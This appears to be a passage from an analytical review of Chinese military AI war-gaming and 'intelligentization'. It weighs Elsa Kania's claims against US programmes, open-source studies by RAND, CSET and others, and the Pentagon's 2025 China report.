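Kania gives no figures to support her comparison with the United States. American work on AI war-gaming has been easier to find in 2025 and 2026. AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies* describes the GenWar Lab at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland. Users can describe a plan in ordinary English, and a language model connected to a military simulation returns a likely outcome in about a minute. Traditional modelling studies take months but are far more detailed. In early 2026 the lab was experimenting with using AI to play both friendly and enemy teams. Kevin Mather, one of its leaders, said that imitating an adversary was much harder. The PLA faces the same difficulty when it tries to build a blue force that fights like Americans.

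The US Army has also used language models in officer training. According to Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), the models played the headquarters above the students' own in a final exercise on large-scale combat at the Army's Command and General Staff College. In October 2026, Wargaming Weekly listed the use of AI in war games that evaluate officers, a Marine Corps tournament between people and AI, and the Naval War College's first conference on AI in war-gaming.

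The dates give Kania some support. The Naval War College's conference came nine years after the Chinese forum where Prophet made its debut. China's national competition also attracts many people. But these are public events, and both countries presumably do some of their most important work in secret. Many of the Chinese players are also students. A fair comparison would need figures on how many serving officers play against AI each year and how often, which neither country publishes.

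Kania was probably right about public contests in 2019, but there isn't enough evidence to say who was ahead in AI war-gaming as a whole. The gap has probably narrowed since, and some of it was deliberate. Compton and colleagues acknowledge that critics consider the Naval War College behind the times, but reply that more technology doesn't automatically make a game more rigorous. If they are right, the PLA could play many more AI games than the United States and learn less from them.

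### Influence and miscalculation

AI war games can influence PLA thinking if officers believe them, even if the games are inaccurate, so Kania's conclusion doesn't depend on their accuracy. This influence is more likely now than in 2019 because the force-wide trials have far more units using war games. Kania offers no example of the PLA changing a plan or doctrine after a result in an AI war game, which would be direct evidence.

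Officers' trust in games that are wrong could lead to the miscalculation that Kania worries about. Compton and colleagues explain how this could happen. Players can argue with a human umpire who rules that a missile salvo has sunk a carrier, but they tend to accept the same ruling from a computer that presents it with a chart, even though it depends on guesses about weapons that nobody has used in war. Players may also learn to "beat the machine" instead of the enemy, and then change real war plans to match.

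*AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025), an essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, argues that Chinese officers soften bad news for Xi, so planning software trained on their reports would be too optimistic about a war over Taiwan. The essay relies on a comparison with Russia's misjudgement of Ukraine and has little evidence about any Chinese program. The falsified certificates that Jones and colleagues describe make the argument more plausible, because they show that bad information does enter the PLA's records. The most experienced generals are also gone, so fewer people have the standing to tell Xi that a game is wrong.

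War games can reduce overconfidence too. If the blue force keeps sinking the landing fleet in the games, that is a strong argument against sending a real one. Whether the PLA's games make a war more or less likely therefore depends heavily on whether officers report red's defeats or adjust the rules and play again.

Foreigners can misjudge the military balance as easily as the PLA can. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, expects the risk of escalation to rise if the PLA adopts AI-enabled command, since outsiders would not understand how it reaches decisions or what data it uses. Reports about the staff assistant could already cause such a misjudgment. Chinese researchers tested it as an aid to sorting information, against five people in a simulation, but an American planner who took the headlines literally would believe that China has a machine that commands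 better than experienced officers.

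## Intelligentization and the article's place in Western analysis

AI war games are one part of the PLA's wider push for intelligentization. Kania's China Brief article describes intelligentization as the use of AI to "enable and enhance a range of future military capabilities", a definition broad enough to cover war-game programs, self-steering drones and software that sorts satellite images. Kania (2017) notes in *Battlefield Singularity* that the Chinese term could also be translated as "smart". She chose the clumsier English word partly to show the parallel with informatization (*xinxihua*), the stage before it.

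### What the word means

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernization as a move from mechanization to informatization and then to intelligentization. Probasco and colleagues, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explain mechanization as the adoption of advanced machinery, informatization as the use of networks and data, and intelligentization as the use of AI and other emerging technologies. For example, adopting a tank is mechanization, linking it to a drone and a headquarters is informatization, and using AI software to find an enemy vehicle in the drone's video and recommend which tank should fire is intelligentization.

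The stages overlap. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, the national five-year plan that began in 2021 called for the military to speed up the "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Some officers treat intelligentization as part of the information revolution rather than a separate stage. Major General Wang Kebin, a former head of informatization on the PLA's General Staff, presented it as the last phase of that revolution, after digitalization and networking. On this view, intelligentization solves a problem that informatization created, because sensors and networks now produce more data than commanders can use.

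Automation is an older and narrower idea than intelligentization. An automated system carries out a task by itself, as a ship's defences can when they fire at an incoming missile. Intelligentization implies that the machine also makes some judgments, such as predicting an enemy's next move or choosing between plans, and that the force reorganizes to take advantage of this. The PLA's usage blurs the difference, since its official dictionary defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to "automatically" pursue, distinguish and destroy targets.

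Prophet 1.0 probably followed hand-written rules, which would make it closer to automation than its publicity suggested. It would still count as AI under Kania's definition in *Battlefield Singularity*, which includes expert systems.

### The two official texts

Kania relies on two official texts from 2017. One is Xi's October report to the 19th Party Congress, in which he urged the PLA to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The same sentence called for better joint operations based on networked information systems, so he was also asking for more informatization. Kania wrote that the speech "seems to elevate" intelligentization to a guiding concept for modernization, and its place in the later five-year plan suggests she was right. But Xi didn't mention war games, and he spoke a month after Prophet's first match, so the speech can't have prompted the match.

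The other text is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July. Most of it concerns civilian technology, and it aims for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030. One line calls for AI to support command decisions, "military deductions" (*junshi tuiyan*) and defence equipment. Kania takes "deductions" to mean war-gaming and operations research. This reading is reasonable because the Chinese term for war-gaming, *bingqi tuiyan*, also contains *tuiyan*. In 2017, though, she wrote only that the phrase "seemingly" covered planning, analysis, war-gaming and simulation. The plan therefore supports war-gaming only as one activity among several.

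### A forecast, a goal and a slogan

People use "intelligentization" as a forecast about war, a goal for the PLA, and a slogan. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others, so it helps to distinguish them.

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, expected AI to bring a "profound military revolution". Some PLA writers go further and predict a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for people to follow. Commanders would then supervise machines without taking part in each decision.

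The forecast could be wrong even if the PLA gets all the AI it wants. Kania saw signs of "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" among PLA writers. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, raises the same doubt in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Noon finds it unclear whether China is close to a real military revolution or is merely following a path the United States took after the Cold War.

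Outsiders can, at least in principle, check progress towards the goal Xi set in his speech by looking at what the PLA buys and how it trains. But the PLA could adopt AI widely and find that it helps most with routine work such as supply and translation.

"Intelligentization" becomes a slogan when officers attach it to a project because their leaders like the term. Kania anticipated this in 2017, when she suggested that the armed services might invoke intelligentization to compete for funding.

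Chinese writers often leave the term undefined. Most of the 52 Chinese articles examined for CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) didn't define intelligent warfare. Chinese strategists and academics have published thousands of pieces on the subject, so the proportion may be different in the rest. But the official documents are no clearer. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* describes the definitions as "purposefully vague" and notes that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare.

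The vagueness may be less deliberate than CSET thinks. Kania found no agreed theory of AI in warfare within the PLA in 2017, and an organization that hasn't settled on a theory will also produce vague definitions. Either way, a rise in articles about intelligentization doesn't show that the PLA has a worked-out plan.

### Speculation, experimentation and implementation

Kania's statement that the PLA was still in a process of "speculation and experimentation" draws on a 1999 article by the American strategist Thomas Mahnken about detecting military innovation in other countries. Mahnken divides innovation into three stages, each of which should leave different evidence. During speculation, officers and scholars discuss new ways to fight, so the evidence is mostly what they write and say. During experimentation, the military tries some of these ideas in war games, trials and prototypes. During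 implementation, the military makes them routine, and the evidence would be new doctrine, permanent units, standard equipment and regular training.

The contests are Kania's best evidence that the PLA had gone beyond speculation. In November 2017 she placed the PLA in the "early stages of speculation and experimentation", and by April 2019 her judgement had changed little, except that she had dropped the word "early".

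Most later evidence still points to experimentation, though on a larger scale. The state broadcaster described the force-wide war-gaming of 2025 as trials, and researchers had tested the AI staff assistant only in simulation. The PLA is much further along with computer war-gaming that doesn't use AI, since thousands of officers had used Hu Xiaofeng's system by 2014.

Changes in doctrine would be good evidence of implementation, but they may come years after AI enters everyday use. The PLA issued its current joint doctrine in November 2020, and the previous generation dated from 1999. According to the US Department of Defense, PLA leaders have complained that the system for issuing doctrine prevents regular updates.

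### Kania's other writings

Kania had already covered most of the article's themes in *Battlefield Singularity*, published by the Center for a New American Security. It discusses drones, missiles, cyber operations and electronic warfare, and a short passage on war-gaming mentions Prophet's 7–1 win. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reposted the report's summary. Three issues before Kania's article, China Brief ran *A Smarter Battlefield?*, on the PLA's emerging concepts for "intelligent operations".

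In June 2019, two months after the article, Kania testified on Chinese military AI before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. She returned to war-gaming in her slides from that September and in her report with McCaslin. Kania (2020) concludes in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* that China's progress in "intelligentized" weapons had built on its strengths in missiles and unmanned vehicles, and that outsiders could not easily judge how sophisticated the weapons were. *The Elsa Kania Bookshelf* (2021) lists a book, *Fighting to Innovate*, that she expected to publish in 2022.

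There is some evidence that other people read the article, but none that it had much influence. Taiwan's defence ministry published a Chinese translation in July 2019, in its journal of translated military writing. The introduction emphasizes the use of AI games to improve commanders' strategic thinking. In a 2021 journal article, Kania cited the piece as "an initial analysis" of the trend. When CNA listed earlier research on the subject that year, it named her 2020 paper on weapons rather than this article. Later analysts make similar points about war-gaming, but they could have got them from the same Chinese sources.

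### Three ways to study the PLA from open sources

Kania worked from a handful of press reports and official documents. Three studies from 2026 use far more material. Jaehwan Lim searched the PLA Daily, CSET collected procurement notices, and Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND read Chinese journals and newspapers for *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*.

| Study | Evidence | Main finding |
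|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers, plus senior officers' public statements | The PLA wants AI to improve its "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it |
| Lim | More than 145,000 PLA Daily articles, January 2018 to June 2026 | Articles that reserve final authority over AI for human commanders rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025 |
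| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, January 2023 to December 2024 | The PLA is experimenting with AI in every domain, often through small, quick projects |

RAND's approach reveals doubts that counting keywords would probably miss. Wang and colleagues found that many PLA decision-makers were starting to see major obstacles to integrating AI, and that success might create new weaknesses an enemy could exploit. But people who write about what the PLA should do may not know its current practices.

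Lim's method is better for following a theme over time. He searched the full text for combinations of keywords, which measured how often the newspaper used certain ideas but did not involve a close reading of each article. Statements about human authority rose 3.4-fold, but the newspaper's AI-related articles also increased over the same years, from 967 to 2,513. As a share of these articles, the statements rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Articles that linked AI to command roughly tripled, which accounts for most of the increase.

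The counts therefore show a steady official position more than a growing worry. It contrasts with Kania's 2017 suggestion that the PLA might be more willing than the United States to take humans "out of the loop". Both could be right, since Kania described what some PLA thinkers discussed and Lim measured what the official newspaper printed, but neither shows how much freedom the PLA would give a machine in a war.

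Procurement notices show more directly what the PLA is doing. CSET used keywords and a language model to find the AI-related notices, translated them with a language model, and reviewed a large subset by hand. One notice was for software to help operational commanders plan their response to major events. Another was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so CSET suspected that the PLA was experimenting and didn't expect every project to succeed.

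CSET sees these notices as support for the 2017 plan's line about command decisions and military deductions. They are much less informative about war games, because the study largely left out requests related to education and training, where the PLA would probably advertise for AI opponents. The notices are also no longer online, and CSET doesn't cite them individually, so other researchers can't easily check its reading.

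### The Pentagon's assessment

The December 2025 edition of the US Department of Defense's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, has a short section on war-gaming. That edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. The Pentagon judges that the PLA is "almost certainly" working to add more AI to its war games.

The Pentagon's account of why the PLA holds war games resembles Kania's. The Pentagon says the PLA believes it must develop theories that accurately predict future warfare, and that it tests its concepts, plans and doctrine with war games and experiments. Kania wrote that the PLA hoped to "design" future warfare, and the Pentagon uses the same word to describe the purpose of the PLA's core operational concept. The PLA envisions a commander's staff running a game to show the likely results of different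 plans, and the commander using those results to adjust the operation. Like T2COM, the Pentagon describes blue forces modelled on the US military.

This is good support for the claim that the PLA wants war games to shape its thinking, but weaker support for the claim that AI games have done so, because the section doesn't name a program or give an example of a plan that changed. The Pentagon doesn't show its evidence for the judgement about AI. If it relied on the same Chinese publications as everyone else, its judgement adds little independent confirmation. It also has an incentive to overstate the Chinese threat, because its budget depends partly on how seriously Congress takes that threat, although the wording here is fairly restrained.

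### Propaganda and signalling

Nearly all the public evidence is material that Chinese institutions chose to release, and they may have wanted to impress people. An earlier CSET paper acknowledges that critics might dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk", a game-theory term for messages that require nothing of the sender and so need not be true. Holding a contest takes more resources than giving a speech, but a machine's victory over human players is still good publicity. It could attract students to military research at home and make foreign governments think that the PLA is further ahead than it is.

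Even propaganda shows what an institution is willing to endorse. Nothing appears in the PLA Daily without authorization, as Lim points out, so the PLA endorses a line that the paper repeats for eight years, whatever individual officers think. The procurement notices are harder to dismiss as propaganda, because suppliers need to know what the PLA wants, and false requests would bring it bids for things it didn't need. The PLA probably publishes the notices partly to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry.

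But requests don't always lead to purchases, and CSET could not tell whether the projects produced anything that worked. Kania warned in 2017 that some research probably left no trace in open sources, and CSET's collection contains no classified documents. The public record may therefore give too much weight to showpieces such as the contests and miss the PLA's best systems.

Foreigners' direct experience of the PLA is a partial check. Jones and colleagues drew on accounts from military personnel of several countries who had encountered it at sea, in the air and on land. Flying near Chinese fighters can give a foreign pilot some idea of how well they are flown, but no information about their commanders' war games.
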